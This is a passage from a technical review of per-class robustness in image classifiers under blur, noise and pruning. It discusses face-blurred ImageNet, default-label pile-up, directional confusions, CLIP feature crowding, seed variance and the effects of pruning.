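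What the blur covers matters too. Yang and colleagues measured how much of each object lay under a face box, and found correlations of 0.32 with the top-1 loss and 0.46 with the top-5 loss. Three classes of things that people wear or hold at the face lost especially much:

| Class | Share of object covered by faces | Loss of top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 points |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 points |
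| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 points |

These networks had trained on blurred faces, so they could have learned other ways to recognise a mask. They still did worse, which suggests that the blur removed useful information that other parts of the picture couldn't fully replace.

The largest changes in top-1 accuracy have a different cause. They come in pairs of similar classes, one of which gains about as much as the other loses:

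| Class | Top-1, original | Top-1, blurred | Top-5, original | Top-5, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo dog | 50.8% | 38.0% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Siberian husky | 46.3% | 63.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Projectile | 35.6% | 21.7% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| Missile | 31.6% | 45.8% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Tub | 35.5% | 27.9% | 79.4% | 75.6% |
| Bathtub | 35.4% | 42.5% | 78.9% | 80.8% |

When human faces are blurred, Eskimo dogs lose 12.8 points and Siberian huskies gain 16.9, even though most photographs of these dogs contain no human face and so hardly change. Training on the blurred images moved the boundary between the two classes. Yang and colleagues found that when the breeds are hard to tell apart, networks trained on the original images tend to predict "Eskimo dog", while networks trained on blurred images tend to predict "Siberian husky".

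The average top-1 accuracy of the two breeds actually rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.6%. Their top-5 accuracies hardly changed, since a network can list both breeds among its five answers. Average precision, which measures how well a network ranks a class's own images above all others, also rose by about half a point for each breed. The networks trained on blurred images were therefore about as good at recognising an Eskimo dog as before. (Tubs are a partial exception, because they also lost 3.8 points of top-5 accuracy.)

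A large drop in one class's top-1 accuracy can be misleading if it happens while accuracy rises for a similar class. Checking the similar class's accuracy and the top-5 accuracy helps distinguish a shift between the two labels from a real loss of recognition. Blur can also shift predictions from many classes to the same few labels, not just from one breed to another.

Yang and colleagues blurred only faces, so a class's drop depended partly on how often people appear in its pictures. Whole-image blur, by contrast, covers ostrich and harmonica pictures alike. They also blurred the training images, which a standard ImageNet-C test does not do. These figures therefore don't show how much each class drops under ordinary blur.

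In a test closer to the ImageNet-C setting, Yang and colleagues took 24 networks trained on original images and blurred faces only in the test images. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. ResNet50 also lost 0.7 points, compared with 0.1 when faces in the training images were blurred too. Much of its loss may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with blurred faces, although the training recipes weren't identical. They report only overall accuracies for this test, so it doesn't show whether masks and harmonicas would lose more than 9 points.

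### Which causes have experimenters changed?

An experiment that changes a suspected cause gives better evidence than a correlation across classes, because classes may differ in many other ways. The experiments below show that several causes can affect recognition. None of them measured how much each class's accuracy drops under whole-image blur, so we can't use them to determine how much of a particular gap each cause explains.

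| Suspected cause | Intervention | Correlation only |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on certain frequencies | Removing frequencies from test images; changing textures in training images | Shortcut classes are more accurate on ImageNet-C |
| Close rival | Comparing the same ducks with cars, cats or pigeons | Large opposite changes occur in pairs of similar ImageNet classes |
| Blur over the object itself | Blurring faces, which lowered accuracy on masks and harmonicas | Classes with more of the object covered lose more |
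| Uninformative background | Blurring the object and adding the background as a second source of evidence | None |
| Small object size | None | Detectors are less robust on classes of small objects |
| Few examples | None | Almost no relation with the robustness of detectors |

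## Why do degraded images pile up in a few predicted classes?

Suppose a test set has ten classes with 1,000 noisy images each, and a model labels 3,000 of the 10,000 images "frog". Only 900 of those are frogs. Accuracy for frogs is therefore 90%, which could easily make frog look like the most robust class. But precision for the "frog" label is only 30%, because the other 2,100 images show cats, trucks and other classes. The model labels noisy images "frog" by default, and the high accuracy for frogs depends on this.

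The model still recognises frogs to some extent, since it labels 90% of frogs as "frog" but only 23% of other images. A model that labelled every image "frog" would score 100% on frogs, with a precision of 10%. The 90% therefore reflects both real recognition and a general tendency to predict "frog", so it should be read alongside the precision or the number of "frog" predictions.

The default answer lowers accuracy on the other nine classes. The model labels 2,100 of their 9,000 images "frog", so their average accuracy can't exceed 77% even if it makes no other mistakes on them. The class drop can also mislead. If the model recognised 85% of the frogs in clean images, their drop would be −5 points, which would wrongly suggest that noise makes frogs easier to recognise. The high frog accuracy that Benz and colleagues found under Gaussian noise also came from this kind of default to "frog".

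### Bottles, dogs and birds

One way to summarise a model's answers is their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread over the labels:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of all answers that go to label $k$. With 16 labels, the entropy is 4 bits if the model uses them equally often and 0 if it always gives the same answer. Entropy isn't very sensitive to a single default label. In the frog example, if the other 7,000 answers are spread evenly over nine labels, the entropy is 3.10 bits, not far below the ten-class maximum of 3.32.

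The best-known examples of default answers come from older networks, dating from 2012 to 2015. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed people and three networks the same kinds of photographs, with equal numbers from 16 everyday classes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then clicked one of 16 icons. In the noise experiment, the researchers converted the pictures to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 30%, and added a random number between $-w$ and $w$ to each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

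| | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, $w=0.1$ | Favourite answer, $w=0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | Bottle, 92.3% of images |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | Bottle, 85.7% of images |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | Dog, 62.5% of images |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | Answers fairly even |

Only one image in 16 showed a bottle, so at most 6.8% of AlexNet's "bottle" answers could have been right. The most frequent answers usually differed between networks and between types of degradation. They also didn't reflect class frequencies in the training data, which would have been a sensible basis for guessing.

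Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pile-up. Geirhos and colleagues also compared people and networks at noise levels where both were about 17% accurate, which took a noise width of 0.60 for people but only 0.10 to 0.19 for the networks. The networks still favoured a few labels, while people kept using all 16. This comparison may make people look slightly better than they are, because someone who sees only noise can deliberately vary their guesses, while these networks label each image independently.

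Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the work to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 human trials in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. All three networks they tested, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, became more biased towards certain classes as the images got worse. ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle" under strong uniform noise. Under phase noise, which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture, it classified most images as "dog" or "bird".

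Part of the bias towards dogs could come from the scoring. The networks had learned 1,000 labels, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the labels in each of the 16 classes. More than a hundred of the labels are dog breeds, so a network that spreads its probability over many labels will tend to score highly on "dog". This can't explain the bias towards "bottle", which combines far fewer labels.

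### Which way do the errors run?

If a network has a default answer, its errors should run mainly in one direction. For example, a network that defaults to "frog" should label many noisy cats as frogs but few noisy frogs as cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured this asymmetry in data that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018.

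Write $C_{ij}$ for the share of images of class $i$ that receive label $j$. If a network labels 20% of cats "frog" and 2% of frogs "cat", the difference for that pair is 18 points. With 16 classes there are 120 such pairs, and Caglar and colleagues summarise them in three ways:

- Breadth is the share of pairs in which the two directions differ at all.
- Strength is the average difference among those pairs.
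- An overall index compares the matrix of errors $C_0$, in which the correct answers are set to zero, with its mirror image:

$$A=\frac{\lVert C_0-C_0^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert C_0\rVert_F}$$

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The index is 0 if errors are equally common in both directions, and reaches its maximum of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ if every confusion is one-way.

| | Breadth | Strength |
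|---|---|---|
| People | 71% of pairs | 4.2 points |
| All networks | 54% of pairs | 14.1 points |

People made slightly lopsided errors across many pairs of classes, while the networks made strongly lopsided errors in fewer pairs. The difference in strength is more reliable than the difference in breadth. Every observer had an average strength between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12.1 to 15.4 for the standard networks and most of the networks trained on distortions. Breadth depends on the number of trials and errors, because a pair with no errors in either direction counts as symmetric.

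On average, about five classes received more of the networks' errors than chance would predict, compared with six for people. But the networks' most common wrong answer made up a much larger share of their errors than people's did, and it changed more from one degradation to another. A model can therefore over-predict a different class under each corruption, and a confusion matrix that pools all corruptions could hide this.

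Caglar and colleagues repeated the analysis on 15 newer models and found the same tendency. Every model family made stronger and more one-way errors than people did. One group included CLIP and other models whose mistakes most resemble people's on an existing benchmark. Its overall index was 1.30, close to the maximum, compared with 0.88 for people.

They also tested three networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using three types of corruption from ImageNet-C at two severities. They estimated that the errors were effectively spread over about 4 to 24 wrong labels, compared with about 46 in a simulation with the same error rates but only weak biases. So errors on ImageNet-C concentrate on a few labels, though not on just one or two. The published range pools the corruptions, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is for each type.

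### Weak classes and classes that attract errors

A class can receive many wrong predictions without being the one that the model recognises best. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measured the two properties separately on CIFAR-10. Their class false positive score is the share of all the model's errors that end up in a given class:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(j)=\frac{\text{images wrongly labelled }j}{\text{all wrongly labelled images}}$$

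The scores of all classes add up to 1, so an even spread over ten classes would give each a score of 0.1. If the model in the frog example makes 5,000 errors in total, "frog" has a score of 2,100 / 5,000 = 0.42. The score doesn't measure how many errors there are. If a model made only ten errors, four of them "frog", that class would score 0.40, so the raw count is useful too.

Medi and colleagues tested six kinds of network trained to resist adversarial attacks. On clean images, the networks were least accurate on bird, deer and dog, but they most often mislabeled other images as airplane or cat. On the natural corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, those three classes still had the lowest accuracy, and cat still had the highest false positive score. The paper shows these values only in charts, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

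Medi and colleagues also ran adversarial attacks. The networks classified the fewest images correctly for deer, and they labelled many images of other classes "cat". Attacks that tried to force a particular label succeeded more easily with "cat" than with "deer". The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that because cats vary so much in appearance, the networks learn a large and irregular region for them, which images of other classes can easily enter.

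The paper defines class accuracy incorrectly. Its formula also counts as correct every image of another class that the network doesn't assign to the class in question, which means no class could score below the model's overall accuracy. The paper reports several classes that do, so its charts presumably show ordinary per-class accuracy.

These results concern networks trained against attacks, and a normally trained network may have other favourites.

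### How crowded features produce a default answer

Degraded images may pile up in a few predicted classes because corruption makes the representations of different images more alike, crowding them into one region. If that region lies on one class's side of the decision boundaries, the classifier gives most of the images that class's label.

Write the representation of a corrupted image as $z=c+\alpha u$. Here $c$ is a point common to all corrupted images, $u$ is what distinguishes this image from the others, and $\alpha$ is the share of that difference that survives the corruption. With last-layer weights $w$ and constants $b$, the true class $k$ leads the default class $j$ by

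$$\alpha\,(w_k-w_j)\cdot u+\big[(w_k-w_j)\cdot c+b_k-b_j\big]$$

The first term is the evidence from the image, and it shrinks with $\alpha$. The term in square brackets doesn't depend on the image. If it is negative, it favors the default label for every image of class $k$, and the model predicts that label once the first term is too small to outweigh it.

Here is an invented case in which the common point favours "frog" by 3 units over each of the other classes:

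| True class | Evidence from the clean image | Lead at $\alpha=1$ | Lead at $\alpha=0.5$ | Lead at $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 20 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Cat | 10 | 7 | 2 | −1 |
| Deer | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Frog | 10 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

(The lead is over "frog" for the first three classes and over the nearest rival for frogs. A negative lead means a wrong label.)

Deer fail first and trucks last, while frogs never fail, although they start with no more evidence than cats. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every class, corruption does equal damage to all four. The outcomes differ because of the initial evidence and the position of the common point.

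*Uniformity First* provides evidence for the crowding. It uses a uniformity loss, the average of $e^{-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2}$ over pairs of images, to measure how close together CLIP's image representations are. All representations have length 1, so the loss would be 1 if they were identical and 0.14 if every pair were at right angles. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Images | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Uncertainty of predictions |
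|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 67.0% | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult but uncorrupted photographs) | 32.9% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Defocus blur | 28.2% | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Motion blur | 19.1% | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 0.86 | 3.8 |

CLIP's representations of different images crowd much closer together under noise. If all pairs were equally far apart, their cosine similarity would be about 0.67 for clean images and about 0.92 for noisy ones, where 1 means identical. Low accuracy does not always come with this crowding. CLIP has almost as much trouble with ImageNet-A photographs as with defocused ones, yet its representations of the ImageNet-A photographs stay nearly as spread out as those of clean images.

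The last column is the entropy, in nats, of the predicted probabilities for a single image, so it measures uncertainty about that image rather than how predictions are spread across classes. CLIP becomes much less certain under noise, but it could still predict the same class every time. If all the images have nearly the same embedding, they will get nearly the same probabilities, and the same class will be slightly more probable than the others each time.

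A second finding supports this explanation. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports that Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's representations vary less, both within and between classes, as corruptions get stronger. Less variation within a class would be harmless by itself, but less variation between classes is a problem because the class boundaries stay where they were.

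This evidence supports the first half of the mechanism better than the second. A uniformity loss can't show which class the crowded region belongs to, and the work on "bottle" answers didn't measure representations. Caglar and colleagues suggest that one-way errors could come from representations that collapse together, but they describe it as an open question. A direct test would be to record the representations and predicted labels for the same corrupted images and check whether the average representation gets the over-predicted label.

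### Is blur different from noise?

The evidence that networks fall back on a default answer is much stronger for noise than for blur. For noise, Geirhos and colleagues named the favourite labels and in 2017 reported the exact share of answers each received. Their 2018 experiments included Gaussian blur with a width of up to 40 pixels, on pictures 224 pixels wide. The networks became more biased under blur too, but Geirhos and colleagues named no favourite label for it. They found that ResNet-152 became more confident again at the strongest blurs, even though there was less to recognise, and they link this to the network limiting its answers to a few classes.

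Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, compared blur and noise in a small experiment. They used eight easy classes, including llamas and flamingos, and showed each picture to eight people for a tenth of a second. They adapted VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet50 to the same classes with 200 clean photographs. For each distortion, they subtracted the best network's confusion matrix from the human one, using ResNet50 for noise and VGG16 for blur.

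Dodge and Karam found that under strong distortion, a network trained only on clean images tended to predict a single class whatever the picture showed. When they adapted the networks again with a mix of clean and distorted images, the confusion matrices became more like those of people. They report this in words and colour charts, without naming the most often predicted class or giving its share of predictions. They also used only 80 test photographs for each distortion, or ten per class if the classes were equal in size.

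The testing method could also have hidden part of the problem. To save time with the human subjects, Dodge and Karam showed the most distorted version of each picture first. If the answer was right, they counted all milder versions as right too, and they applied the same rule to the networks. A network that answered "llama" to every heavily blurred picture would get credit for every llama picture at every blur level without recognising any of them.

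CLIP's representations also crowd together less under blur than under noise. In *Uniformity First*, the uniformity loss is 0.68 to 0.74 for the four blurs and 0.84 to 0.86 for the three noises. Part of the gap probably arises because the noises are harder, since CLIP correctly classifies 12% to 28% of blurred images but only 6% to 8% of noisy ones. The loss doesn't follow accuracy exactly, though. CLIP is more accurate on low-contrast images than on elastically distorted ones (17.9% against 13.4%), yet the low-contrast representations are more crowded (0.74 against 0.71).

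Blur and noise may differ in how they produce default labels. A blurred beach and a blurred forest still have different colours and layouts, but noise adds a similar texture to every picture, which could push all the representations in the same direction. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2017 that networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. If so, the default label under noise should be the class with the most noise-like texture, and blur should produce default labels only when little of the layout is left. Nobody has tested this prediction with blur and noise set to levels that give the same accuracy.

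### What retraining and adaptation restore

A simple way to spread a network's answers more evenly is to make its class probabilities more equal and then sample labels from them. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50. When they matched the spread of people's answers at a noise width of 0.1, the network's accuracy fell below 10%, while people scored 75%. An even spread of answers therefore doesn't show that a network recognizes images well, and random sampling can't restore the lost evidence.

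Training a network on a distortion greatly reduces the pile-up. When Geirhos and colleagues did this, the networks recognised images with that distortion better than people did, and their answers were spread almost evenly over the 16 classes. This held even at difficult levels, where accuracy was low, so missing information does not make the pile-up unavoidable.

However, the benefit of training on distorted images didn't carry over to new distortions. Networks trained on every distortion except uniform noise, or every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), scored only 11% to 14% on the one left out, where chance is about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

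Caglar and colleagues examined the direction of the remaining errors in two groups of distortion-trained networks, one trained on single distortions and one on mixtures. Both groups matched people on the overall asymmetry index. The average strength of their asymmetries fell to 3.0 and 2.5 points, slightly below the human level, but breadth was only 50% and 58%, compared with 71% for people. Training had therefore removed the strong one-way errors without producing the broad pattern of weak ones that people show.

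The missing breadth may not matter much in practice. Both groups of networks were more accurate than people, and a network that makes fewer errors confuses fewer pairs of classes. On a measure of how strongly errors concentrate on one class, the networks trained on single distortions scored 0.15, compared with 0.18 for people and 0.41 for the ordinary ResNet-152. Training therefore achieved most of what someone worried about over-predicted classes would need.

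*Uniformity First* presents UnInfo, a method intended to undo the crowding without labels or advance knowledge of the corruption. UnInfo is a form of test-time adaptation, meaning it adjusts the model during use. For every 64 test images, it updates a small set of extra weights in CLIP's image encoder to lower both the uncertainty of the predictions and the logarithm of the uniformity loss.

Many earlier methods only lower the uncertainty. If most images have already received the same label, that could just make the model surer of it. UnInfo therefore changes the balance between the two goals according to how varied and confident the predictions are:

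$$\text{loss}=v\times\text{uncertainty}+\frac1v\times\log(\text{uniformity loss}),\qquad v=e^{I-3}$$

Here $I$ is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all 64 images get identical predictions, $I$ is 0, so the uncertainty has a weight of 0.05 and the uniformity term a weight of 20. If every image gets a different label with full confidence, $I$ reaches its maximum of about 4.2, and the weights become 3.2 and 0.3. Another term keeps the predictions close to those of a slowly changing average of the model, which makes the updates more stable.

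UnInfo was more accurate than unadapted CLIP on all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5. Some competing methods were less accurate than unadapted CLIP, even when they had labelled examples from the corrupted test set. *Uniformity First* used four of the corruptions, including defocus blur and Gaussian noise, to choose UnInfo's settings, so the comparison isn't completely independent. The accuracies pool all 1,000 classes, so they don't show whether the gains were in classes whose images had been misclassified under a default label.

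## Do models of equal accuracy fail on the same classes?

On clean photographs, models of equal accuracy mostly fail on the same classes, even when their designs differ. It is much less certain whether this holds under corruption. Retraining a network with a new seed can change its overall accuracy on pixelated images by several points while barely changing its clean accuracy, and few studies have checked which classes gain or lose accuracy when this happens.

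The answer affects whether a user can avoid a weak class by switching to an equally accurate model. If every model with 70% accuracy on blurred images fails on cats, switching among them won't help. If some fail on trucks instead, as with the invented models A and B, a pet owner can choose one of those.

### How alike are two class profiles?

Benz and colleagues compared the class profiles of several convolutional networks on clean images. They first subtracted each network's mean accuracy, so a class with 84% accuracy in a network that averages 93% has a deviation of −9 points. They then computed the cosine similarity of the deviations for each pair of networks:

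$$r=\frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k y_k^2}}$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two networks' deviations on class $k$. The similarity is 1 if the deviations have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. (The paper doesn't say outright that it used deviations here and not raw accuracies. But raw accuracies would put nearly every pair close to 1, and one pair scored 0.64.)

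A similarity of 0.88 sounds like near-agreement, but it leaves room for large differences. If both profiles have the same standard deviation $s$, the typical difference between the two networks on a class is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1K\sum_k(x_k-y_k)^2}=s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $r=0.88$, this is about half of $s$. The last column of the table applies the formula to the published similarities.

| Clean images compared | Similarity | Typical class difference, as a share of the spread |
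|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), two small networks | 0.64 | 85% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | about 0.84 on average | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | above 0.83 | up to 58% |
| ImageNet | above 0.88 | up to 49% |
| ImageNet, networks trained to resist attacks | above 0.92 | up to 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | above 0.93 | up to 37% |
| CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with different optimiser settings | above 0.97 | up to 24% |

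A spread of 15 points is realistic for ImageNet. If class accuracies follow a bell curve, that spread would put the easiest and hardest thirds of the classes about 33 points apart, close to the 34 points that Cui and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50. With that spread, a similarity of 0.88 means a typical difference of 7 points per class between models. If these differences also follow a bell curve, about 40 of the 1,000 classes differ by more than 15 points.

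Benz and colleagues conclude that disparities between classes come from the dataset's features and not from the architecture or the optimiser. This seems right for the broad pattern on clean images. But they didn't match the networks on accuracy, and they tested them all on the same photographs. Some of the agreement between networks may therefore come from particular photographs that are hard or wrongly labelled, rather than from the classes.

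### How much can a seed change a class?

A difference between two architectures means little until we know how much two training runs of one architecture differ. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Its accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. He also ran 50 seeds each for three pretrained networks on ImageNet, two of them self-supervised:

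| Network | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 75.48% | 0.10 points | 0.44 points |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 75.15% | 0.08 points | 0.37 points |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised | 76.83% | 0.11 points | 0.46 points |

Every run of a network started from the same pretrained weights. The seed changed only the new last layer and the order of the training images, so training from scratch might produce more variation.

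Most of the variation in accuracy between training runs is luck with the test photographs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Errors on different photographs were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs labelled one photograph correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

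Neither Picard nor Jordan reports how much the accuracy of each class varies between runs, but it can be estimated if classes vary independently. ImageNet accuracy is an average over 1,000 classes, so the accuracy of one class should vary about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ times as much as overall accuracy. If the overall standard deviation is 0.1 points, the standard deviation for a typical class would be about 3 points, and that of the difference between two runs about 4.5 points. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, so Jordan's overall standard deviation of 0.15 points would correspond to about 0.5 points per class.

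This changes how the ImageNet similarities look. With a spread of 15 points, two runs of the same recipe should have a similarity of about

$$1-\frac{3.2^2}{15^2}\approx 0.95$$

Benz and colleagues report exactly this value for Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, their most similar pair. The per-class differences between these two architectures may be no larger than those between two training runs of one of them with different seeds. Even at a similarity of 0.88, seeds could account for more than a third of the squared differences. This rough estimate suggests that the architectures agree better than the raw similarities imply.

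### The same recipe on corrupted images

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They also took BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the networks on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

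| Images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Pixelate | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |

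The ResNet-50s have nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but the standard deviation of their accuracy is 24 times as large on pixelated ones. A network's clean accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy under corruption. Networks that did well on one corruption were also not reliably better on another, since every correlation was compatible with zero.

Luck with individual photographs can't explain the largest of these figures. If errors on different photographs were independent, as on clean CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for 50,000 pixelated images would be at most 0.18 points, and for motion blur at most 0.13. The observed values are about 13 and 5 times as large, so a new seed must change the answers on many corrupted photographs together. (For brightness, the observed variation is close to what chance could produce.)

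These figures all cover the whole test set. A shift of 2.4 points in overall accuracy could mean that all 1,000 classes shifted by 2.4 points, or that 100 classes shifted by 24 points and the rest didn't change. A new seed might also change which label the model tends to give degraded images, which would change many predictions at once. D'Amour and colleagues don't report the per-class accuracies needed to distinguish these possibilities.

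Jordan found a similar contrast among 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. After removing variation due to the choice of test images, he estimated that the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. He doesn't know why the models differ more on unfamiliar images.

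D'Amour and colleagues come closest to a class-level result in a study of skin photographs. They trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions, varying only the random starting weights for fine-tuning, and measured accuracy separately for each skin type. Accuracy differed more between networks on some skin types than it did overall, but small groups would produce this by chance. To account for that, they shuffled the skin types among the photographs many times and recomputed the variation.

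| Skin type (Fitzpatrick scale, from light to dark) | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows much sign of an effect of the seed, and the evidence is weak. Its p-value of 0.03 is one of four tests and would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

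Seed choice can matter far more for adversarial robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points in certified robustness over only ten seeds. Results may well differ for natural corruptions, because no attacker searches for each network's weak points.

Two studies described earlier compared several networks by class under natural corruption and got different results. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested under strong noise did not all share a default label, whereas the six that Medi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C had the same weak classes, perhaps because all six had been trained to resist attacks. Neither study settles the question, because neither matched the networks on accuracy or measured how much results vary between seeds.

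### Networks with deleted weights

Developers often shrink a network by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. This usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) shows that this small reduction is uneven across classes.

They trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each level of pruning. For each network, they subtracted the overall accuracy from the accuracy of every class, so that a general decline wouldn't count as a change in the class. At each pruning level, they then compared the 30 pruned values for each class with the 30 unpruned ones using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different means without assuming equal spreads. A class counted as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or less.

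| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Loss | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 0.22 points | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 0.81 points | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 1.66 points | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 4.08 points | 637 |

Some affected classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the losses were much larger on average than the gains. On CIFAR-10, pruning never affected more than two of the ten classes.

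The 68 classes at 30% pruning are not much more than the 50 or so that 1,000 tests would flag by chance, while the 372 at 70% are far more. The test is also very sensitive, so a class can be "significantly affected" without becoming noticeably worse. If a class's accuracy varies by about 3 points between seeds, 30 runs on each side can detect a change of about 1.7 points, which is less than one photograph in 50. And since all the runs were tested on the same 50 photographs of each class, the result might not hold for new ones.

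Hooker and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, and concluded that it does less uneven harm than pruning. They mainly compared one kind of quantization, which affected 119 classes, with 90% pruning, which affected 637 but also lowered accuracy much more. Networks with 30% pruning had the same average accuracy as the quantized ones, 76.46%, but pruning affected only 68 classes, compared with 119 for quantization. The counts don't show how large the changes were.

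Hooker and colleagues compared the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks with that of the 30 unpruned ones, and found that at 90% pruning they differed for 10% of the test set. They then asked 85 volunteers to describe a sample of 1,230 photographs. Of the photographs whose prediction had changed, 44% required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Visible corruptions such as blur were about equally common in both groups (14%), so they don't seem to explain which photographs are sensitive to pruning.

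In a separate test, Hooker and colleagues measured the pruned networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over severities:

| Images | No pruning | 90% pruned | Loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 points | 5% |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 points | 8% |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 44.7% | 5.1 points | 10% |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 31.8% | 5.4 points | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 32.9% | 12.6 points | 28% |
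| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 points | 40% |

They conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. This is clearly true for noise. For defocus blur, however, pruning costs only about one point more than on clean images, and the relative loss looks larger mainly because accuracy under blur starts lower. (The paper gives both 5 and 50 as the number of networks behind these averages.)

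Hooker and colleagues counted the classes affected by pruning on clean images, but measured the effect of corruptions only over the whole test set. We therefore can't tell whether the classes that pruning harms are also the ones on which pruned networks lose accuracy under blur. Someone with the trained networks could check by counting correct answers per class on ImageNet-C, without any new training.

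### Convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP

Pruned networks still share an architecture, so models with different designs or training data might differ more. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared two pairs of models, each pair nearly equal in clean accuracy. One pair was ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and a vision transformer, both trained with supervision and both 85.5% accurate on ImageNet. The other pair had the same two designs but was trained on captioned images, as CLIP is, and scored 66.3% and 67.0%.

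They grouped mistakes by what was unusual about the photograph, using 16 factors such as pose, style and darkness, and not by class. For each factor they computed an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

The two supervised models had similar error ratios for nearly every factor, differing only for unusual style and for objects partly hidden by a person. The two CLIP-style models differed on style, darkness and photographs with several objects. All four had their highest ratio where the object's texture was unusual. This suggests that convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy fail for similar reasons, at least on clean images. But two models could have the same error ratio for dark photographs and still fail on different classes in them.

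The CLIP-style models had lower ratios than the supervised ones but made more than twice as many errors overall. A ratio of 1.5 for a model with a 33% overall error rate means an error rate of about 50% on that factor, whereas a ratio of 2 for a model with a 15% overall error rate means only 30%. Comparing the two training methods fairly would require models with the same accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues left out self-supervised models because they behaved like supervised ones in preliminary tests, possibly because their training also ended with supervised learning on ImageNet.

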